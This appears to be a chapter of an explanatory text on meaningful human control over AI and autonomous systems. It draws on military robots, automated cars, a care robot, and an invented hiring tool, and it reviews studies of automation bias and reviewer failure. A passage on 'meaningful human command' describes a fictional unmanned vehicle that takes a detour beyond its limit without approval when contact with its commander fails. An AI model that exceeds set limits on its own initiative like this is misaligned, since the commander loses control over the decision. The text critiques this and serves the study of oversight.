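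When a system leaves its domain, it needs a fallback state. Stopping is not always harmless, although people tend to assume it is. A car can often stop safely, but not in every tunnel. Rakow and colleagues propose that the car estimate the last moment at which a person's decision could still be useful, and prepare a manoeuvre that limits the harm if none arrives. The obvious fallback for the interview tool is to stop scoring and send the applications to recruiters, which only works if the employer still has enough recruiters.

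### The Goalkeeper gun and the empty domain

The best example of a confined system in use is Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by the defence company Thales that shoots down missiles and can fire autonomously. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO discuss it in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). Navies use the autonomous mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, because falling debris does less harm there and the targets are clearly identifiable.

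The researchers use the example to argue against banning every autonomous weapon that is not under meaningful human control. Inspectors can test a weapon for illegal chemicals, but they cannot tell whether it is under meaningful human control by examining the weapon alone, because control also depends on the people and the context. A complete ban would also give up benefits, and the researchers ask whether it is moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot failed to meet the requirement in all possible conditions. They would instead restrict autonomy to certain contexts. Armed land robots, for example, might operate on open battlefields but not in cities, where there are more likely to be civilians. The researchers treat such a context as part of the system's moral ODD, which they define as the conditions in which the system, given its design, will operate in a way people consider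 morally acceptable.

Goalkeeper's limits work well because they are easy to measure and closely connected with what matters morally. Hardly anyone lives on the open sea, and nearly everything that approaches a warship at missile speed is a missile. The limit for land robots is weaker because an open field may contain farmers or refugees, and a robot could kill them without leaving the permitted area. In both cases, designers use a physical condition as a stand-in for a moral one, and they need evidence that the two coincide where the weapon will operate.

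Van Diggelen and colleagues say that the moral ODD may be empty, meaning that no context is acceptable, which amounts to banning the system. They think this is true of systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable to keep under meaningful human control. A design team that reaches this conclusion should stop, because adding features will not help unless they change what made the system unacceptable.

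The interview tool could have an empty domain too, although it can do much less harm than a weapon. If facial expression and tone of voice turned out to reveal nothing about conscientiousness, it would be unfair to recommend applicants on that basis for any job, and even the permitted use in the table would have to be removed. The domain might also be empty in practice because meeting all the conditions costs more than the tool saves. Following York's advice to keep narrowing the conditions until the developers can demonstrate safety could also leave an empty domain. Few teams seem likely to report this result, since they usually work for a company that wants to sell or use the product. A team is therefore more likely to be honest if it draws up the moral ODD before the company has spent much money.

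### What a test can establish

The ISO draft calls for objective boundaries and for tests within the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. A tester can create rain of a known intensity and see whether the car slows down, then try to switch on the automation in a storm and see whether it stays off. Some limits of the interview tool are just as easy to test, for example by submitting a current employee's file and checking that the tool rejects it.

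Suppose the company reorganizes and makes all its staff reapply for their jobs. They are both applicants for listed vacancies and current employees who may be about to lose their jobs, so the use is arguably both permitted and forbidden. Testing the software will not settle the question. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of a moral ODD to stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and many of the relevant things cannot be quantified. They write that whether a system keeps within its moral ODD is "not a binary check" and requires people to deliberate about the particular context. The team could at least put such borderline cases to applicants, staff and recruiters before deployment. If they agree, the team can turn the answer into an ordinary test, and if they don't, it should name someone in the moral ODD to decide.

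Few researchers seem to have specified, monitored or tested a moral operational design domain (ODD) since Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed it. The ordinary ODD is spreading faster. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, recommends it for all uses of AI. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) makes it one of two main steps towards responsible AI, but puts ethical considerations in a separate set of requirements.

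Rakow and colleagues come closest to a specification. Their "value-aligned" ODD, which develops an earlier sketch of a moral ODD, combines a ranking of goals that the vehicle may trade against each other with a set of conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, each with a required level of confidence. In their example, a car on a motorway may choose freely between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. It can enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer, and the car must ask the driver if it predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this limit.

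A tester could check almost all of these conditions, but they mostly concern time and traffic. The moral content is in the ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that what it means for a car to act on a ranking is still an open question. As an approximation, they suggest patterns such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. This is testable, but a car could satisfy it by saving fuel only where doing so doesn't slow it down. The researchers report no experiment.

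De Sanctis and colleagues built and tested software that keeps a care robot within what they call an "ethics-respectful" region, though they do not use the term moral ODD. The robot helps people with diabetes to exercise and eat properly, under nine rules with exceptions. For instance, it closes the door before a training session if the patient cares about privacy, unless the room is too warm (26°C or more), in which case it asks for permission to leave the door open. When the conditions of a rule hold, the robot is in an "ethics-critical" region, and the software makes it carry out the action that returns it to the ethics-respectful region. The robot cannot return from the third region, which is called "ethics-disregarding".

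The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, and the software chose the action required by the rules every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, so speed is not an obstacle with a set of rules this small. However, the conditions came from the test program rather than the robot's sensors, so the result shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that a robot can tell when a patient is in pain or cares about privacy. The team also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot.

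Whether these are the right rules is a separate question. The researchers revised them after interviewing four academics who had published on rules of this type, and did not report interviewing patients or nurses. Even these four disagreed about a clause on consent to data sharing. One considered it a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the first view.

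De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete, so the robot could enter the ethics-disregarding region. The software would not detect this, because it treats the robot as within the acceptable region whenever no rule applies. It would respond to a patient with a problem nobody had anticipated exactly as it would to a patient with no problem.

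## Dividing control among designers, deployers and operators

The researchers who wrote the care robot's nine rules, the hospital that decided to use it and a nurse in the room with a patient all have some control over the robot. If the patient had a problem that no rule covered, the researchers would probably be elsewhere, and the nurse might not know the rules. Discussions of control tend to concentrate on the person nearest the machine. Calvert notes, for example, that one framework for autonomous weapons includes only one human agent, the operator.

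An operator at the controls can still have little control because of decisions other people made earlier. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes to faulty sensors connected with a new automatic control system, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not understand the system or even know that the aircraft had it. In the military, the decisions behind an attack are spread over many more people. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides these decisions into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war.

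### Proximal and distal reasons

To list who controls what, a team can use a scale that Calvert credits to the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. It orders people's reasons from proximal to distal, according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is proximal because it directly affects what the car does next. The driver's plan to get home is more distal, and the social values expressed in traffic law are more distal still. The more distal reasons explain why a system has a particular strategy, while the proximal ones explain how it carries that strategy out.

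Several reasons can explain the same movement. A car may turn right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home and go to bed early. A reason can be "proximal" even when the person is physically far from the vehicle. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle around a crater on Mars has a proximal reason, although the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

Calvert and colleagues extend the scale from people to vehicles and infrastructure, such as road layouts and traffic lights, because designers build human reasons into both. They acknowledge that the exact position of some items on the scale is open to discussion, but do not think much depends on it.

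The scale does not settle the more important question of whose reasons should take priority. A designer could program a car to follow the most proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one, which would put traffic law above the driver's wishes. The opposite rule would give the driver more freedom. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons, the reasons that really count in favour of an action, and that building one that tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic.

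Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory makes reasons relative to the person who has them, at least if tracking plays an important part in assigning responsibility. The theory would then conflict with many versions of consequentialism, which hold that everybody has the same reasons. If he is right, a team that settles every conflict by adding up the consequences for everyone may be contradicting the theory it means to apply.

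### Prior and real-time control

People also control a system at different times. Van Diggelen and colleagues call it prior control when someone decides before a moral problem arises, and real-time control when someone decides as it arises or shortly before. Either kind can be exercised close to the operation or far from it. An operator who programs a drone's route in the morning is close to the operation but exercises prior control, while a regulator who grounds all drones during a storm is further away and exercises real-time control.

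Prior control leaves time to deliberate, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about the situation in which their decision will take effect. With real-time control, they can know much more if the system gives them the information, but they may have no time to think. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the best solution will typically be to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

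The researchers hold that meaningful human control requires people to make all the moral decisions, although machines may carry them out. They say that a guided torpedo only carries out a decision the crew made at launch. The answer is less clear for a mine that explodes when it recognizes a certain ship's acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The more room the machine has to interpret the instruction, the weaker the claim that a person has already decided. They concede that there is no clear boundary and that experts will have to judge.

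Choosing training examples is also a form of prior control. When developers trained the interview-scoring tool on past performance reviews, they made a decision that affects how it scores every future candidate.

### Patterns for dividing the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe ten "team design patterns", which are reusable ways to divide moral and other tasks between people and machines. In one pattern for real-time control, the machine does the routine work until a person notices a moral problem and takes over. For example, if civilians appear while a drone is surveying an area at low altitude, its operator decides whether to continue the close inspection or fly the drone higher to protect their privacy.

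With prior control, someone would set a rule before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone would follow it. The operator would not have to watch constantly, but the drone would also stay high if the civilians were injured and signalling for help. In one variant, several people set the rules together. Another variant combines prior rules with a person who can still decide at the last moment, and it suits the drone better if the connection holds.

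Two more patterns give the machine a computational model of morality. In one, the machine makes the moral decisions itself, and in the other, it only recognizes that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. Some critics think the first pattern is incompatible with meaningful human control. The researchers reply that if all the values in the model come from people, one might call this indirect human control, and that it may be the only feasible kind in some complex tasks.

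They say the patterns support meaningful human control but do not guarantee it. Someone still has to make sure that a handover does not surprise the operator, and that whoever sets the rules knows enough about where the machine will go.

### The trial with eight soldiers

Van Diggelen and colleagues tested an early design with eight soldiers, who walked through a virtual town on a treadmill. In the scenario, an explosion has damaged a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another covertly gathers intelligence. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Robots work out of sight, search a house, help to prioritize casualties and lose their network connection.

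Some of the soldiers objected to approving many of the robots' activities. They considered human control important, but not if it increased their workload. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit the communication load, and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. The soldiers also felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, so the researchers added requirements to keep them aware of its location and activities.

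These requirements conflict because every report on a robot's activities adds to the communication load. Prior control might reduce the number of approvals, but it does not help a soldier know what is happening behind a wall. In a workshop a week later, participants also pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan. They thought robots would need instructions for foreseeable deviations, so prior control would take more preparation.

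The trial shows how operators can change a design before anyone has built it, but not which pattern works best, because the researchers had not yet committed to any. They report what the soldiers said about their experience of control, but do not compare how well the soldiers controlled the robots under different designs.

### Three ways to map the chain

At least three frameworks cover everyone from the legislator to the operator. The first is Comprehensive Human Oversight, which Calvert attributes to Verdiesen and colleagues. It is a grid for autonomous weapons with three layers: the technology, the people who interact with it, and the institutions that govern them. Each layer is split into phases before, during and after deployment, which makes nine blocks. For example, a UN mission mandate belongs to the governance layer before deployment, and a damage assessment belongs to the technical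 layer afterwards.

A grid like this makes omissions easy to spot. For a fully autonomous weapon, two of the nine blocks are empty because, during deployment, no independent institution oversees the weapon and no operator controls its particular actions. A team could fill in the grid for the interview tool in an afternoon and might well find that nobody is responsible for watching it between audits. But the grid does not show how much control each block should contain, so a team could be too reassured by seeing a name in every block.

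Elands and colleagues describe the second framework, from TNO, as four nested loops. The governance loop produces laws and principles. The design loop determines how people can control the system and which limits they can set. The configuration loop implements and sets those limits, and the operation loop covers the system in use. Each loop constrains those inside it. Experience from operation can restart any of the other loops, which is the framework's main advantage over a plain list of responsibilities.

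Elands and colleagues illustrate the loops with a fictional UN compound under attack from small drones carrying grenades. The commander watches approaching refugees through her own drone and shoots down only the attacking drones that are not above them. When she loses the picture, she can keep shooting blind, cease fire, or switch the defence system to automatic. The system still receives data from her drone, and its designers have programmed it not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic, and whether that is a good decision depends on one the designers made long before.

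Calvert's own framework is the most general. Its nine principles come from work on defence, driving and healthcare, and from related concepts such as certification and contestable AI. Besides tracking and tracing, they include involving many stakeholders, making clear how person and machine share control, and providing redundancy in case either fails. The framework also defines three levels by their distance from operation. The user, the technology and any remote supervisor are on the closest level. The designers, those who train users, and the operating environment are on the second, and government, regulators and society are on the third.

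Calvert and colleagues also ask how each of these can improve control over time. In "explicit distal updating", someone at a distance deliberately changes the system or the user's role, such as through a software update or a training course. In "implicit proximal updating", the user or the machine learns from its own experience. Experience does not always improve control. A reviewer who has confirmed 300 rejections without a complaint may learn to stop reading the files. As a machine learns, its behaviour may also move away from what its designers understood. Calvert and colleagues cite Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that learning systems are very hard for people to predict and control, which was the original worry about responsibility gaps.

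There is little evidence so far that any of these frameworks gives people more control. Elands and colleagues describe their method as "still heavily under research". Calvert gives a short example in which a hospital has to define whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for an AI diagnosis, but reports no trial. Calvert also says that tracking is harder to capture in the framework than tracing, because someone must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The grid is probably best for finding gaps, and the other two frameworks for deciding who should fill them and how changes reach the system.

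### Who decides what in the interview tool

The table below applies these ideas to the interview-scoring tool. Like the earlier tables, it is invented.

| Who | What they decide | When | What should make them reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (lead developer) | Training data; which features of an answer affect the score; how far lighting or background may change a recommendation | Before sale and at every software update | Reviewers keep overturning rejections for the same reason |
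| Employer (head of recruitment) | Which vacancies use the tool; the pass mark; how many reviewers there are and how long they get per file | Before each recruitment round | Reviewers run out of time, or the auditor objects |
| Reviewer | Whether to confirm or overturn each proposed rejection | Before the candidate hears the result | The candidate supplies new information |
| Auditor | Whether the others have kept to the requirements, and whether to recommend suspending the tool | Before first use, every six months and after major updates | Candidates complain, or the records are incomplete |

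Only the reviewer exercises real-time control, within limits that the vendor and employer have already set. If the pass mark is so high that the software proposes 900 rejections a week, the reviewer's authority to overturn each one will not help much. Whether the people in the table can carry out their assigned tasks is a separate question.

The table omits candidates because they make no decisions, although they bear most of the consequences. If the employer lets them choose an interview with a person instead, the table should include a row for them, with a deadline early enough for their choice to affect the outcome.

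### How divided control fails

Suppose a rejected candidate asks who made the decision. The vendor says the employer set the pass mark, the employer says a reviewer confirmed the rejection, and the reviewer says the score was low. The auditor has checked that the reviewer spent six minutes on the file. All of them may be telling the truth, and each has controlled something, but perhaps none of them understands the decision well enough to answer for it. This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

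Involving more people would probably make this worse. Tracing requires one person with both the technical and the moral understanding, so the team should name someone for the whole chain as well as for each part. For the interview tool, the person for the whole chain could be the head of recruitment, as long as the vendor must explain the scoring and the employer can suspend the tool without the vendor's consent.

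Control can also fail when people make the important decisions at design time and nobody can change them later. The counter-drone example comes close to this. Elands and colleagues say the operator must take over in situations that the system's goals and model of the world do not cover. But their commander switched to automatic because she could no longer see the refugees. If the system then met something its designers had not foreseen, she would have to take over without the information she needed. Real-time control can therefore serve as a fallback only if someone has made sure that the operator will still have what she needs to take over.

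A third failure is that lessons from operation never reach those who could redesign the system. Comprehensive Human Oversight applied its grid to Dutch military missions and found that post-mission reviews often did not influence the next mandate. One likely reason was that the Netherlands conducts the reviews, while the UN or NATO writes the mandates. An employer and a software vendor could easily have the same problem, especially if their contract doesn't specify who must report what.

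Calvert and colleagues attribute aviation's low accident rate partly to the systematic reporting of all incidents. They also describe how accidents involving automated cars can lead the public to demand regulation and manufacturers to change their designs. But when a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, there is no visible accident to report, and the employer never finds out how good that person would have been. The team would have to create the evidence, for example by having recruiters who can't see the software's scores interview a random sample of the people it would have rejected. If many of them turned out to be suitable, the vendor would have a specific problem to fix.

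### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with a term that fits how armed forces already delegate. Hepworth and colleagues define control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In war, they argue, an enemy can jam the connection this requires, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Under "mission command", which many Western armies say they follow, commanders state the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risk they accept, and let subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines and base accountability on the controls and norms of the whole unit.

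Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would lengthen the journey by more than 5%, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns. The researchers present this as the kind of initiative expected of a human subordinate.

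The objection has some force against demands for constant supervision, or for a human action to start every attack, as in Article 36's original proposal. It has much less force against the theory of tracking and tracing, which never required direct operation. A commander who sets limits in advance exercises prior control, which van Diggelen and colleagues already describe in one of their patterns. The term "meaningful human command" goes back to a 2023 paper by Devitt. Hepworth and colleagues explain that Devitt took the idea from advance care directives in medicine, which also involve deciding beforehand. Command therefore looks more like one form of meaningful human control than a replacement for it.

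Changing the term would also leave the main difficulty in the example unsolved. The order included no instruction for what the vehicle should do if it needed a decision and could not reach the commander. The commander approved the detour only after the vehicle had started it, so the approval did not control the decision to leave the route. If the soldier had died on the way, it would have been unclear whether to blame the commander for an incomplete order or the developers for how the vehicle weighed the mission against its limits. The commander could have covered this case with one more instruction, such as to put the patient's survival before the time limit whenever contact fails.

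Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between commander and machine cannot be mutual, and that the commander can only have confidence in what the machine will do within defined bounds. Yet they would let a machine divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. The commander would then need to know whether the 5% limit still applied to each of those machines, and who had checked.

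## Matching responsibility to ability and authority

A team can assign every decision about a system to a named person and still give some of those people work they cannot do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to rule this out with the third of their four properties. It requires the people who must answer for a system to have enough ability and authority to control it, so that they are not there only to take the blame.

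### The ordering and its breaches

The researchers take their test from work by Flemisch and colleagues on cooperation between people and machines. A person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Responsibility, authority and ability can't be measured on one scale, so it is easier to match them item by item. People should have the authority to control everything they must answer for, and the ability to control everything they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Machines can also have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility, so a person must answer for whatever the designers allow a machine to do.

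A driver's authority exceeds their ability when they may take over from an automated car at any moment, but the car warns them only at the last second, leaving no time to steer. Similarly, an employer has no real control over hiring software if the employer sees the assessments only after the selection is over.

A reviewer has more responsibility than authority when they must answer for each rejection but need a manager's consent to overturn one. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call this kind of position a "responsibility-authority double bind".

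A person's ability may exceed their authority without breaching the rule. If a reviewer can spot a wrong rejection but isn't allowed to overturn it, the employer wastes the reviewer's knowledge, but this is unfair to the reviewer only if someone then blames them. In one sentence of their practical advice, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that authority should not be smaller than ability. The sentence appears in both the preprint and the published article, but it is presumably a slip, since it reverses the rule they have just stated.

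The ordering should not excuse people who cause their own inability, such as a drunk driver or a reviewer who skipped the training. It also sets only upper limits on responsibility, so an employer could satisfy it by holding nobody responsible for anything, which would create a responsibility gap. A team therefore has to check that someone is responsible for each decision and that nobody is responsible for more than the ordering allows.

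### A capacity audit

To audit against the ordering, a team lists each person's duties, permissions, information, time and skill, and looks for duties the person lacks the means to carry out. The example below is invented.

| | Reviewer | Head of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer for | Each of 450 proposed rejections a week | The pass mark, the review process and the chain as a whole |
| May | Overturn any rejection | Change the pass mark, hire reviewers, suspend the tool |
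| Sees | The recording and an unexplained score | Weekly totals and the vendor's account of the scoring |
| Has time | 15 hours a week | 2 hours a week |
| Has skill | Long experience of hiring sales staff, none of hiring engineers | Good knowledge of recruitment, little of how the tool fails |
| Shortfall | Time, an explanation of the scores, knowledge of engineering jobs | Any figures on wrong rejections |

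The reviewer has 15 hours a week for 450 files, or two minutes per file. The requirement is six minutes per file, which was the project manager's guess and would take 45 hours. The reviewer can therefore meet the requirement for only 150 files a week and must either skip the other 300 or rush all 450. The list of permissions does not show this problem, because the reviewer is allowed to overturn anything.

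The employer could add two reviewers with 15 hours each. This would fix the shortage of time, but if the new reviewers also know nothing about engineering jobs, the three together would not be much better at judging engineers than one.

It could instead lower the pass mark until the tool proposes only 150 rejections. Recruiters would then interview the other 300 candidates. If an interview takes half an hour, that is 150 hours a week, five times as long as the extra reviewing would take. Using the tool for fewer vacancies would avoid these interviews, but someone would have to screen the applications for the other vacancies by hand.

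The easiest remedy is to assign the reviewer less responsibility. The reviewer would answer for a random sample of 150 files, and the head of recruitment for the other 300. This is fair to the reviewer, but it abandons the norm that nobody is rejected unless someone understands the decision and can reverse it. The head of recruitment could defend the policy and perhaps its error rate, but could not tell a rejected applicant among the 300 why they were turned down.

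Adding reviewers seems the best choice, provided at least one of them knows engineering and the vendor supplies explanations. If the employer can't afford that, the tool's full cost was higher than it seemed. Many employers would probably change nothing and let the reviewer keep spending two minutes on each file.

### Measuring a person's causal share

An audit shows whether someone could influence the outcome, but not how much they do. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of this, which they call causal responsibility. For a system that makes a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is:

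Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 0 when the result is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The person's share is 0 if they always follow the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if their decisions are unrelated to the recommendations.

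Suppose 900 people apply in a week. The tool proposes to reject 450, and the reviewer, who sees only those files, overturns 45 of the proposed rejections. That leaves 405 of the 900 rejected, or 45%, so H(X) = 0.993 bits. When the tool recommends a candidate, no uncertainty remains because nobody reviews the file. When it proposes a rejection, the reviewer overturns one in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. Each recommendation occurs half the time, so H(X|Y) = 0.234 bits, and the reviewer's share is 0.234 / 0.993, or about 24%. If the reviewer overturned only nine rejections, the share would be about 7%.

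Douer and Meyer also use the formula to predict the share before a system is in use, based on how well the person and the system each distinguish the two kinds of case. In their example of a weapon that classifies targets, the operator has the final word, but the operator's share still falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at classifying them, and is close to zero when the system is over three times as good. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. The share is higher if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of error is, since the operator then has reason to rely less on the system.

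*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the predictions matched behaviour fairly well. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the participants' actual shares and with how responsible they felt. The one consistent exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was better at it, and so contributed more than they should have.

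The model requires a stable pattern of cases and decisions and a record long enough to represent it, conditions that would not hold while a reviewer is still learning the job. The weapon example also assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is and has information independent of the system's. The model leaves out time, so it reflects a shortage of hours only if someone estimates how much the shortage reduces the reviewer's ability to judge. Because the share is an average, it is a poor guide to any one rejection. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later added two measures for a single past event.

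Even an accurate causal share does not measure moral responsibility. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the 450 files would have a share of about 62%. A reviewer who studied every file and agreed with an accurate tool would have a share of zero, and so would one who confirmed every rejection without opening a file. Only the careless reviewer deserves blame, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these two. It also omits the head of recruitment and the vendor, whose decisions are already part of the tool's output, so a low share for the reviewer doesn't show that nobody controls the system. The measure is more useful as a warning that an organization may be about to blame someone who could hardly have changed the outcome, a use that Douer and Meyer also suggest.

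### Experiments on human review

The audit assumed that a reviewer with enough time and skill would catch the tool's mistakes. The experiment closest to the interview tool gives some reason to doubt this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528. In each trial, a participant chose three of five applicants for a job, with four minutes to read all five résumés. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth had a work history in a different occupation.

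Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only the White applicants for high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants was 90%, compared with 9% when it recommended only the non-White ones. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor.

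Since the four applicants were equally good, no single choice among them was clearly a mistake. The bias appears only across many choices, and a reviewer who handles one file at a time may never notice it. The employer should therefore compare pass rates between groups rather than rely on reviewers to correct the bias. Participants also made individual errors. In 345 of 2,300 trials, they picked the applicant from the wrong occupation, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded these trials because the participants had evidently not paid attention, but an employer can't exclude careless decisions from real hiring.

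The participants were not professional recruiters, and there is some evidence that recruiters do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses data from a real recruitment platform and finds that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. But some of those recruiters searched the database themselves, which is a different task from checking a machine's proposal.

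Medical experiments can measure errors more directly because there is a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test, as the true percentage. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. In 29 others, the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a mistake, and the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong.

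A ten-second limit on half the images did not make these reversals more common, but the average error in them rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. An employer that only counted mistakes would have missed this effect.

A larger trial, in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 and agreed with the AI's wrong one in 93. That agreement is weak evidence of blind trust, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Telling these pathologists to be more sceptical would probably have helped little, since they mostly lacked the ability to diagnose the cases the AI got wrong. An audit should therefore test reviewers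 on cases the system gets wrong, because even excellent average accuracy could show very little about their ability to correct its errors.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with 40 AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. General distrust of AI is not a solution either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

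People also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine on average. Short training courses helped only modestly.

An employer that is 30 hours a week short of reviewing time might consider using a second AI as the reviewer, though someone would still have to answer for the errors it missed. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements. It caught none of the planted errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not test people, but a human reviewer who sees only an unexplained score is in much the same position as the AI without lookups. Adding more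 AI reviewers may help less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that amounted to about two independent votes.

*Counting the Bandages* also offers a way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking every draft saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. By the same arithmetic, if a wrong rejection also wasted ten hours, a six-minute review that caught every wrong rejection would save time overall when the error rate was above 1%. But the employer pays for the review, while the candidate bears most of the loss from a wrong rejection, so an employer that considers only its own costs will check too little.

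### Moral crumple zones

When a check like this fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, because its human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

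Elish argues that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored problems with the plant's filters, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. In terms of the ordering, the operators had the authority to override the safety system but lacked the information to use that authority well.

Her more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the automation and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced a possible manslaughter charge.

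A moral crumple zone is in a sense the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody is blamed, but it is the wrong person or only one of the people responsible. Measures against gaps can therefore create crumple zones. If a rejected candidate sues, the employer can produce a log showing that the reviewer confirmed the decision, and the log may not record that the reviewer had only two minutes. Naming the head of recruitment as the person who answers for the whole chain carries the same risk, unless the audit covers that job too. In the example above, the head of recruitment had no figures on wrong rejections and could not have known that the process was failing.

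### Loss of skill

A reviewer who passes the audit today may not pass it in two years. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that theories of meaningful human control wrongly treat people's capacity for control as stable and always available. Their most direct evidence is a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres. After several months of routinely working with AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of the procedures they did without it than they had before.

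That study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Margondai and colleagues describe the wider evidence, which includes studies of navigation and essay writing, as "convergent rather than conclusive". They also accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. But a driver or doctor who suddenly has to take over has no time to relearn the skill.

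Skill loss complicates the ordering because the better a system is, the less practice people get at disagreeing with it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even if AI can handle the volume of work, since oversight depends on it. For the interview tool, the employer could give each reviewer 15 files a week without the tool's score or recommendation. At six minutes each, these would take an hour and a half, a tenth of the reviewer's time, which the audit has to include. If reviewers do worse on these files than they did a year earlier, the employer should retrain them or reduce what they must answer for. This would not help when someone's ability fails within minutes. The system may then have to change who has authority while it is running.

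## Changing the system's autonomy during operation

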